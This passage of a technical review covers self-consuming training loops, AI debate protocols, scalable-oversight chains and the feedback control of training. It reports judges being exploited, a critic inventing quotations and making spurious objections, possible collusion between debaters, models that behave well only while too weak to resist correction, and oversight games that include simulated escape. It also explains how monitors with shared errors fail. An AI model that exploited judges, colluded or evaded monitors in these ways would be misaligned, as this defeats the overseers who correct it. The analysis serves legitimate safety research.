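Researchers disagree about how much real data a loop needs over time. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from experiments that the loop needs fresh real data, while Bertrand and colleagues argue that reusing a fixed set can be enough. In a related argument, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes accumulating real and synthetic data instead of replacing the old data in each round. The theorems above don't settle that case because they assume a constant share of real data and synthetic data from the latest model only. If every round added as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start,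 the real share would fall to 10% after nine rounds, and the rest would come from nine different models.

### When a judge selects what the model learns from

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Ferbach and colleagues therefore add a judge. In their theory, the model produces $K$ outputs, and the judge picks one, choosing output $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}},$$

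where $r$ is the judge's score. The next model learns to imitate the selected outputs. The researchers had users of image generators in mind, who typically see four pictures and keep one, but the mathematics is the same for an AI judge.

Imitating the selected outputs has much the same effect as reinforcement learning. When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds, the policy is the same as RLHF would produce from the starting model with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as a penalty of 0.1, even though no step maximises a reward. A small $K$ slows the process, because a round can't make any output more than $K$ times as likely.

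If the loop trains only on selected outputs, the average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score that the starting model can reach. Progress stops only when all outputs have the same score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the starting model restricted to its top-scoring outputs, provided that it produced such outputs with some positive probability. The judge and the starting model anchor this fixed point together. The judge determines which outputs survive, and the starting model determines how common each survivor is.

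Small mistakes by the judge are enough to decide the outcome. Suppose the judge scores a correct answer 0.1 points lower than a wrong one. With a large $K$, the odds of the correct answer fall by about 10% per round, and after 50 rounds they are less than a hundredth of what they were. In the limit the correct answer disappears, as it would if the judge had scored it far lower.

Ferbach and colleagues showed experimentally how a harmless-looking judge can produce this kind of loss. They trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and they selected 2,500. The reward for each image was a separate classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely, so the rule did not explicitly favour any class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes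 became steadily more uneven as the reward rose. When the training data included two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

The mixture formula explains this stability. If selected outputs make up a share $s$ of the training data and the rest comes from a fixed reference, each later model has the form

$$p_t = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}} + s\,q_t,$$

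where $q_t$ is the distribution of the selected outputs. However bad the judge is, the model keeps at least $1-s$ of the reference's probability for every answer. A true score between 0 and 1 can therefore change by at most $s$. With two reference examples for every selected one, that is one third of the scale. The limit applies after any number of rounds, whereas the limits on KL divergence added up when each round's policy became the next reference.

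Ferbach and colleagues also bound the KL divergence from the reference. If there are $\lambda$ selected outputs for every reference example and $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, the divergence never exceeds $-\ln(1-\lambda(K-1))$. For $K = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this is 0.69 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the true score can change by at most 0.59. The direct argument from the mixture gives a tighter limit for this example. Both limits assume that the model learns its training mixture exactly, which a real network does only approximately. They also restrict improvement as much as harm, so a developer who wants large gains from the judge must accept a looser limit.

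The reference data protects less when attackers manipulate the selection. In CIFAR-10 experiments on such attacks in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding real images pulled the model back towards the real mixture of classes, but a limited amount did not defend it against the attack. The mixture formula allows for this, because a large share of selected data lets the attacker influence a large share of the model.

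These results also assume that the standard of selection stays the same. But people's tastes may adapt to what a model shows them, and developers may refit an AI judge to the policy's latest answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which preferences change along with the model, and identifies drifting preferences and a loss of diversity as risks. Reference data can stabilise this loop too. The researchers propose a method for choosing the reference data and its share of the mixture to steer the loop towards a particular end point, though someone must still decide what that end point should be. They tested the method on images and on short news texts written by GPT-2, an early language model.

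### When predictions change the world they describe

In the loops described so far, the model changes its training data by writing it, but a model can also change the data by influencing people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Bertrand and colleagues note the connection to their own results.

Suppose a lender predicts the share of borrowers who will default and charges higher interest when it expects more defaults. The higher payments then cause some borrowers to default. If the default rate would be 10% at a prediction of zero, and every extra percentage point in the prediction adds half a point, then retraining on the latest outcomes gives

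$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + 0.5\,\theta_t.$$

Starting from zero, the predictions are 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on, and they settle at 20%. If each extra point in a prediction added 1.1 points to the next one, instead of half a point, they would keep rising.

The general theorem replaces the factor of 0.5 with three quantities. Sensitivity measures how far the data shifts when the model changes. Strong convexity measures how steeply the model's loss, or prediction error, curves upwards around its minimum. Smoothness measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

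$$\text{sensitivity} < \frac{\text{strong convexity}}{\text{smoothness}}.$$

For squared error, the right side is 1, so the lender's loop converges at 0.5 but not at 1.1. Proposals to treat training as a feedback control problem rely on similar limits on how strongly a system may respond to its own output.

At the stable point, the model predicts the data it brings about as well as any model could. Each round collects new outcomes from the world, so people's actual behaviour helps determine where training settles. Even with this accurate outside signal, training can settle on an outcome that nobody intended. The lender's final prediction is accurate, because 20% of borrowers do default. But half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction, and a lender who wanted fewer defaults would have done better not to raise its rates.

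The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because their loss is not strongly convex and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much a new policy changes its users' preferences. Bertrand and colleagues need weaker assumptions, which have to hold only near the best model, but their guarantee covers only a loop that starts close to that model. Someone has to show by other means that the loop starts there.

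## Debate between AI systems as a way to keep a weaker judge in charge

A training loop can be checked against real data or an answer key, but many tasks have neither. If a model rewrites a large program, for example, a weaker judge may be unable to tell from the code whether it works, so the judge's score is partly a guess. Debate is a proposed way to get a better reward in such cases. A second model looks for flaws in the answer, and the judge has to decide only the point on which the two models disagree.

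### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the debate game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. One model's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. Developers need the debate only during training. Once a model is in use, its opening answer is enough.

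In one example, two models debate where a user should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know either fact beforehand. The judge also didn't need to hear every argument about both places, because a skilled debater would have used a stronger objection if there were one. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

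If both models play perfectly, a debate can settle much harder questions than the judge could alone. To show this, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm $H$ whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one model supplies evidence for "yes" and the judge checks it, they can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a large puzzle has a solution. In a debate, the answer to a question $q$ is "yes" if

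$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\,\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

This means that one model can open with a statement $x_0$ and then answer whatever its opponent says so that the judge finally says yes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

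For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6, but one debater, Alice, says 7. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half that she has counted wrongly. She then splits that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Her split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
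| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests a single number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Bob wins. If a total is false, at least one of its halves must be false too, so Bob can follow the error down to a claim the judge can check. Counting the primes up to a million would take about 20 splits. More generally, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem a debate can settle, the judge needs to query the transcript only $O(\log n)$ times, where $n$ is the question's length.

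The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the last small claim. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. In a small experiment that met this condition, two agents revealed six pixels of an image of a handwritten digit to a classifier, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

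### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob can win the prime-counting debate only if he knows which half is false. With limited computing power, he may know that Alice's argument has a flaw but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and neither debater can work out which. Bob has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. If Alice splits each disputed interval into ten again, his chance of following the error through three levels is one in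 a thousand. Alice therefore almost always wins with an answer that both debaters know is false.

An earlier solution required Alice to write out her complete argument, which for a large program meant explaining every part of the code. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task instead. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches the bottom level, where the judge decides.

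In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% probability of being true, but the probability that all ten are true is zero, which fits Bob's view that the number isn't prime. Alice now has to find a mistake in one of the 90% figures. Suppose she picks a claim at random and says that Bob's figure is too low. If the judge could check the claim, she would gain 0.1 when it was true and lose 0.9 when it was false. On average she would gain

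$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Since Alice can't locate the flaw either, she can't profit from hiding it.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to small errors in the subclaims. A split is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. If 8 of 12 studies favour the drug and a random two of those 8 are wrong, the majority disappears. Each of the 8 had only a 25% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. A 20-step proof is more fragile because one wrong step ruins it. If exactly one random step is wrong, the proof fails even though each step had only a 5% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 20.

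The payments in the debate grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level. If Bob gives a false estimate at the start, he must either contradict himself later or face the judge at the bottom, and this costs him at least $\rho$ times what he gained. Let $d$ be the number of levels. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her splits are stable, then by answering honestly she can earn an average of at least

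$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes dishonest, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's opening answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

where Bob can make $\eta$ smaller by using more computing power. This limit holds even if Alice's splits are unstable and her subclaims are too hard for either debater. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, Bob can remove nearly a tenth of her honest payoff.

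A second theorem applies this to training. If training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy, her opening answers are correct with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a target chosen in advance. This is an alignment guarantee, and it assumes that the judge is right about the small claims at the bottom of the debate.

The other conditions are demanding. To guarantee 95% correct answers with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim on all but about one question in 25,600, and her splits must be stable equally often. With five subclaims per split, the formula allows Bob up to nearly $10^{15}$ queries to Alice per bit of the question, ignoring an unspecified constant, though a practical Bob may need far fewer. The proof builds Bob's strategy step by step with access to the true answers, so it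 shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train him or whether training will find him.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games, but the agents did not learn the intended behaviour. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that revealed nothing useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a well-prepared opponent. This advice comes from the theory, and there is no proof that training this way converges.

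Unstable arguments also remain a problem, because an honest Alice can lose with a true argument that depends on many exact steps. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. They don't know whether a better protocol could remove the stability requirement. Their protocol also doesn't deal with systematic errors in the judge's answers, which is one of many gaps they see remaining before debate could support a complete safety case. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the current version, from July 2026, corrects this.

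### Training with a critic

The first experiments on whether debate helps judges reach correct verdicts had mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews two studies in which debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In later tests with language models, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first improvement in judge accuracy from training the debaters, of about 4%.

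Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate could stop a policy from exploiting its judge. They reused the competition mathematics, policy and frozen judge from the experiment where the policy learned to impersonate the judge. One model played both debaters, with different prompts. As Alice it wrote a solution, and as Bob it wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so if six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

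The judge model could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key. The larger benefit came after the peak, when accuracy fell with further training without Bob but stayed close to its peak with him. This matters most to a developer without an answer key, who can't tell when to stop training.

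The difference between the peaks is less certain than the difference in later training. It comes from three runs without Bob and four with him, and the researchers treated several answers to the same problem as independent in their statistics. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, so slower training may explain some of the delay in exploitation.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge lost accuracy fastest without Bob, more slowly with his critique, and most slowly when Alice could also reply to him. With the reply, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with a critique alone. Both forms of debate train two roles, so the lower learning rate is less likely to explain the difference between them. The comparison does not settle the dispute Wang examined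 over whether the judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy matters more.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He sometimes found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from her solution and wrote in capital letters. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They expect critics to exploit judges unless the rules restrain them. But a short word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

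In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob with the answer key while Alice stayed fixed. He learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Better critics may therefore not be enough if the judge doesn't recognise good criticism.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that had a less favourable result. The experimenters trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics, also with a weaker judge. Accuracy rose, but exploitation got worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of those problems before training, and suspect that this led the experimenters to limit its reasoning artificially. Debate raised accuracy in both studies, but their results differ on whether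 it protects the judge.

Tests without training suggest when a critic should help. In experiments on code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It helped mainly by making judges accept fewer wrong answers, and most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* selected among sampled statements as a substitute for training. Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20–40%, but in some cases it also let the debaters exploit the judge.

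All of this assumes that the debaters really compete, but two models with a shared hidden aim could cooperate to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues propose starting debate training before the models are misaligned enough to do this. In one test, they told Alice to give wrong answers and training overrode the instruction, but they call this a mild test compared with learned misbehaviour.

### Chains in which each system oversees a stronger one

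Kenton and colleagues tested only one step of oversight, because they never used the trained policy to judge a stronger model. In a chain of such steps, an early failure could leave an untrustworthy model in charge of later training.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such a chain is to succeed. They treat each step as a game between a trusted overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. Language models played four such games, and each model received one Elo score as overseer and another as opponent. If these scores are $E_G$ for the overseer and $E_H$ for its opponent, the overseer wins with probability

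$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The researchers then fitted lines showing how both scores change with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. In the debate game, the judge was the overseer and the debaters were its opponents. On one set of questions, more capable models judged better but were no better at winning as debaters. In another game, one model, the attacker, hid a fault in a program and the overseer looked for it. General ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mostly because stronger attackers more often produced a fault that worked, rather than because their faults were harder to spot.

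A chain divides the total gap in ability into several smaller steps. It succeeds only if the overseer wins every step, so its success rate is the product of the individual win probabilities. Engels and colleagues calculated the rate for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
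| Finding a hidden fault in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from an AI company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Suppose, for example, that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both Elo scores, and that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. The formula then gives these success rates.

| Total gap in ability | One step | Best number of steps | Success with that many |
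|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 1% | 6 | 19% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each extra step is another chance to fail. Even with the best division into steps, every additional 400 points multiplies the chance of success by about 0.58. The outcome also depends on the slopes. Later steps become harder if ability helps opponents more than overseers, but the debate results suggest they could become easier.

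The percentages in the first table are not forecasts for real training, because the games are short, some are role-play, and the calculation extends straight lines fitted to existing models. The debate game also assumes that the debaters don't collude. More generally, a success rate that seems high for one round can be too low for a long loop. If each round has a 95% chance of success, failures are independent, and any failure is permanent, the chance of getting through 20 rounds is 36%. At 99% per round, it is 82%. A 90% chance of getting through all 20 requires a success rate of about 99.5% per round.

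Errors may do less harm in real loops, because a judge that fails on one kind of question can still be useful on others, and a later round may correct some of the damage. But successive models may share blind spots, as Yue and Vance found with judges from different developers, so a mistake could pass along the chain without any overseer noticing it.

An outside check can improve the odds. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of failure, a check catches four out of five failures, and developers repeat the rounds it rejects. About 1% of the accepted rounds are then failures, and the chance of getting through 20 rounds without a failure rises from 36% to 81%. This assumes the check catches failures at the same rate in the last round as in the first, even though the model becomes much stronger.

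## Proposals to treat training as a feedback control problem

Developers can use an outside check to correct a model as well as to reject a bad round. After every round, they would measure how far the model has gone wrong and correct it by a matching amount. Engineers call this feedback control. A thermostat does it by comparing the room's temperature with a setting and switching the heating on or off. Some researchers want to apply it to AI training, especially to self-improvement, in which each model helps to train its successor.

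### Steering instead of aiming

Supporters of this approach argue that a model with reasonably good values might be an acceptable starting point for self-improvement if developers keep correcting it. They object to the common view that the first model's values must be exactly right because any small error will grow. They compare this to launching a rocket at Mars with no means of steering it. On a straight flight of 225 million kilometres, an aiming error of a thousandth of a degree becomes a miss of about 3,900 kilometres, which is more than the planet's radius, so the mission would be hopeless if it depended on the launch angle alone. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure their course and correct it on the way.

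Feedback also works without a detailed theory of the system, as a thermostat does without a model of how air moves around the room. Supporters hope that fairly simple monitoring systems could keep much more capable models behaving as intended. This is the boldest part of the argument, because a model, unlike a room, might try to fool the system monitoring it.

The proposal has four main requirements. Developers need sensors, such as evaluations and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, that cover every important way its values might change. They need actuators, which are ways to change the model, such as fine-tuning it or editing its weights. They also need a target and a way to measure how far the model is from it. Finally, they need to make corrections quickly. This may be easier in training than in spaceflight, because developers can pause training after each round to test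 the model.

An actuator can be imprecise, but it must change the error in the right direction. Suppose a loop multiplies its error by 1.1 each round, and developers then subtract half of the round's starting error. The error falls to 0.6 times its previous size. If the correction has the wrong sign, the error grows to 1.6 times its previous size.

Critics reply that the proposal leaves the hardest problems unsolved. Nobody can predict the course of self-improvement the way orbital mechanics predicts the path of a spacecraft, and a small update might change a model's behaviour abruptly. A model might also behave well only while it is too weak to resist correction, in which case its good test results would be misleading. The most basic objection is that control theory doesn't provide a way to measure how far a model is from the intended values. It helps when measurements are late or noisy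 and corrections are weak, but if developers had a fast, accurate measure, they could simply train the model to reduce that distance.

### Four ideas from control theory

A state is stable if a small disturbance stays small. This section uses a stronger sense, in which the disturbance also dies out. The corrected loop above is stable at zero error because its error shrinks by 40% each round, while the uncorrected loop is unstable.

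Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. For the corrected loop, the square of the error works, since it falls by 64% a round. For a training loop, the counterpart would be a measurable fault, such as the rate of wrong answers on a trusted test, and engineers would have to prove that every round reduces it. The proof has to cover every state the loop might reach, so a falling curve from one run is not enough.

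A Lyapunov function can prove that a loop settles at a particular point, but that point may not be the desired one. If the error follows $e(t+1) = 0.8\,e(t) + 1$, the function $(e-5)^2$ proves that the error settles at 5 rather than 0. The convergence theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* has a similar limitation because it concerns the model's confidence, not its correctness.

A system is observable if its measurements over time are enough to determine its full state. Training loops are often not observable. For example, Yue and Vance's models had stopped answering questions about former states, but this did not show in their accuracy and abstention rates.

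A system is controllable if the available inputs can move it to any desired state. Reinforcement learning gives developers limited control in this sense, because it can only reinforce answers the policy already produces. A developer might detect that a model lacks a skill and still be unable to add it by changing the reward.

### When corrections arrive late

Evaluations take time, so a correction may respond to a model that no longer exists. Let $e$ now have a sign, with positive values for a model that is too agreeable and negative values for one that is too harsh. If the measurements are $d$ rounds old, the loop becomes

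$$e(t+1) = 1.1\,e(t) - 0.5\,e(t-d).$$

Suppose the first error, of size 1, appears in round 0. Without a delay, the error shrinks steadily, but with a delay, the correction continues after the error has gone and causes an error in the opposite direction.

| Delay in rounds | First peak | First trough | Second peak | Second trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | −0.23 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 1.21 | −0.89 | 0.66 | −0.50 |
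| 3 | 1.33 | −1.79 | 2.41 | −3.34 |

The loop is stable with delays of up to two rounds and diverges at three, even though the sensor is perfectly accurate and the correction is the same size in every case. At three rounds, the developers in this example make the model alternately too agreeable and too harsh, by a larger amount each time.

With a delay of three rounds, the loop is stable if the correction removes between about 10% and 41% of the measured error, instead of 50%. The usable range narrows as the delay grows. At ten rounds, no fixed percentage works, because any choice is either too weak to stop the growth or strong enough to cause growing swings. Pausing until the test results arrive avoids the problem, but it slows training, and some effects of a model on its users may take months to appear.

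### Perrier's stack and his worked example

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research relies too much on observations of particular models, and he proposes using control theory to address this. He also argues that the field lacks a common way to say where in an AI system each safeguard acts, so he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers. In order, they are physical hardware, system software, AI frameworks, model architecture, training, behaviour, interpretability, rewards, interactions between AI systems, and society.

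In RLAIF, the judge's preferences belong to the reward layer, the updates to the training layer, and the resulting answers to the behaviour layer. A fault that appears in the answers may therefore need a correction in the training data or the reward. Perrier wants each layer to have its own controller, with guarantees that the next layer up can rely on. The stack helps in deciding where to put a safeguard, but it doesn't provide those guarantees.

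To show how one might, he works through a linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, a standard exercise in control theory. The name refers to linear equations, a quadratic cost, and noise that follows a bell curve. Let $w_t$ be the model's weights, $u_t$ the update that the controller chooses, and $y_t$ a measured score, for example for toxicity. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top}w_t + v_t,$$

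where $\xi_t$ is noise in training and $v_t$ is noise in the measurement. The read-out $c$ specifies how much each weight contributes to the score. The controller tries to minimise a total cost that includes the squared distance between the score and its target, along with penalties for large weights and large updates.

The solution uses a Kalman filter to estimate the weights by combining a prediction with the latest score, and a feedback rule to choose the update from that estimate. Engineers can design these two parts independently and still get the best possible combination, a result called the separation principle.

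For a single weight, if a deviation and a correction of the same size are penalized equally, the best rule removes about 62% of the estimated deviation at each step. If the training noise and measurement noise have equal variance, the filter moves its estimate 62% of the way from the prediction to the new reading. If the measurement noise has 100 times the variance, the filter moves it only about 10% of the way. A developer can therefore calculate how far to trust a noisy evaluation instead of guessing.

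These results depend on assumptions that are much harder to satisfy in real training.

| Assumption | In the example | In training with an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear dynamics | The controller can choose any update | The judge's scores shape the update, and their effect changes with the policy |
| Gaussian noise | Disturbances are random and have no lasting direction | A biased judge can push the same way at every step |
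| Known read-out | $c$ is known and never changes | The link between weights and behaviour is nonlinear and mostly unknown |
| Known target | Someone supplies the ideal weights or score | A toxicity limit is easy to set, but nobody knows the weights of an honest model |

The example also has an observability problem. Without control or noise, its equation leaves the weights unchanged, so repeated measurements of the score all give the same combination of weights. If a model has two weights and only the first affects the score, the second cannot be determined from the score, however many times it is measured. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the second weight at each step, that weight will typically have moved by about 10 after 10,000 steps, without affecting the score.

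This also affects the filter. Perrier uses a steady-state version, in which the uncertainty $P$ about the weights has stopped changing. With his equations, $P$ cancels from both sides of the condition for a steady state, leaving

$$\frac{P c\,c^{\top} P}{c^{\top}Pc + \sigma_v^2} = \Sigma_\xi,$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $\Sigma_\xi$ describes the training noise. The left side can account for noise in only one direction. If training noise affects two or more independent directions, as it would in a neural network, the equation has no solution, and uncertainty about the hidden weights grows indefinitely. This does no harm if the score captures everything the designers care about. If it doesn't, they need more read-outs.

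The controller also has a smaller gap. Perrier's cost function includes a target, but his final feedback rule does not, so the rule steers the estimated weights towards zero. Measuring each weight as a deviation from its ideal value would fix this, but the ideal values would have to be known first.

### Can better control theory answer the objections?

Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too large and nonlinear for this mathematics. He replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. Model predictive control, for instance, plans only a few steps ahead and then replans. The reply is reasonable for building controllers, which often work on systems that engineers understand only roughly. It is weaker for guarantees, because a proof for a robust controller requires a known limit on the error in its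 model, and Perrier gives no such limit for a language model.

He also considers the objection that Goodhart's law defeats any formal objective. He answers that the objection applies to all optimisation, and that minimax methods can allow for the problem by preparing for the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng's worst-case training does something close to this, but its guarantee depends on a trusted estimate of the judge's correlation with the true reward. A minimax guarantee applies only if the true objective is among the possibilities the designer considered.

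### A monitor that shares the judge's mistake

Like a judge's fixed bias, a systematic error in the sensor doesn't average out. Suppose the monitor reads $e - s$ instead of $e$, where $s$ is a mistake that it shares with the judge. If it removes half of what it measures each round, the loop is

$$e(t+1) = 1.1\,e(t) - 0.5\,\big(e(t)-s\big) = 0.6\,e(t) + 0.5\,s.$$

The error settles at $1.25\,s$. For $s = 4$ and a model that starts with no error at all, the loop develops as follows.

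| Round | True error | Monitor's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Eventually | 5.0 | 1.0 |

During the first three rounds, the monitor shows the problem almost disappearing while the true error grows from 0 to 3.9. The reading later settles at a small value, one fifth of the true error. The controller causes most of the damage, even though it works as designed throughout.

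Stronger correction doesn't help much, because it brings the model closer to the monitor's mistaken target. If the loop removes all of the measured error each round instead of half, the true error settles at 4.4. Integral control, which adds up past readings and keeps correcting until the measured error reaches zero, would leave a true error of exactly 4.

AI judges often share errors, so a second judge may not be an independent sensor. A small set of human checks could reveal $s$ if the people don't make the same mistake. Because these checks are used to calibrate the monitor, they can be less frequent than steering the model would require, but they would have to cover the kinds of questions the monitor gets wrong.

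### Controllers that hold KL divergence steady

Developers already use feedback control inside training, mostly to regulate quantities they can measure exactly or estimate well. The usual tool is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which sums responses to the current error, the accumulated past error, and the error's rate of change. Responding to accumulated error removes persistent offsets, and responding to the rate of change counters a sudden rise early.

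*Pixelis* (2026) uses such a controller to adjust the KL penalty for a model that reasons about images. The target divergence from the reference model is 0.15 nats per token. Suppose the divergence was 0.20 at the last step and is 0.25 now, and the accumulated error is 0.15. With the paper's settings, the three terms are $0.30 \times 0.10$, $0.05 \times 0.15$ and $0.10 \times 0.05$, so the controller raises the penalty by about 4%. It keeps adjusting the penalty until the divergence returns to its target.

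Adjusting the penalty during training is useful because the same penalty can allow very different amounts of divergence in different models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses PID control to hold the divergence near 0.15 across model sizes. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the penalty strength ranged from 0.05 to 7.76. *EntroPIC* (2025) instead applies proportional and integral terms to entropy, to keep the policy's answers from becoming too uniform or too random. But divergence and entropy can both stay at their targets while the policy learns a judge's mistakes.

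*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) uses a controller that adjusts the KL limit itself in response to the reward. The controller smooths the reward model's scores and compares their rate of increase with a target of 0.001 per step. If the scores rise faster than that, it lets the policy move further from the reference model, and if progress stalls, it tightens the limit. A separate rule multiplies the limit by 1.2 when scores are climbing and by 0.8 on a plateau, so this rule alone can make the limit 50% looser during a climb than on a plateau. Another rule strengthens the penalty when the policy's entropy is low.

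Giving the policy more freedom when its score rises is sensible if a rising score means that the answers are improving. But the score also rises when the policy exploits a flaw in the judge, and the controller would then give the policy more freedom to do so. The entropy rule might catch an exploit that makes the answers repetitive, but not one that leaves them varied.

The controller keeps the limit between 0.1 and 0.6, so it cannot loosen indefinitely. But these values are averages per token, and the answers in the experiment had about 127 tokens, so the limits correspond to roughly 13 to 76 nats per answer. This is far above the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops giving any protection.

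Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps and compared the method with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | PPO | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Reward in the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.729 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.079 | 0.029 |
| Reward drops of more than 20% | 2 | 0 |
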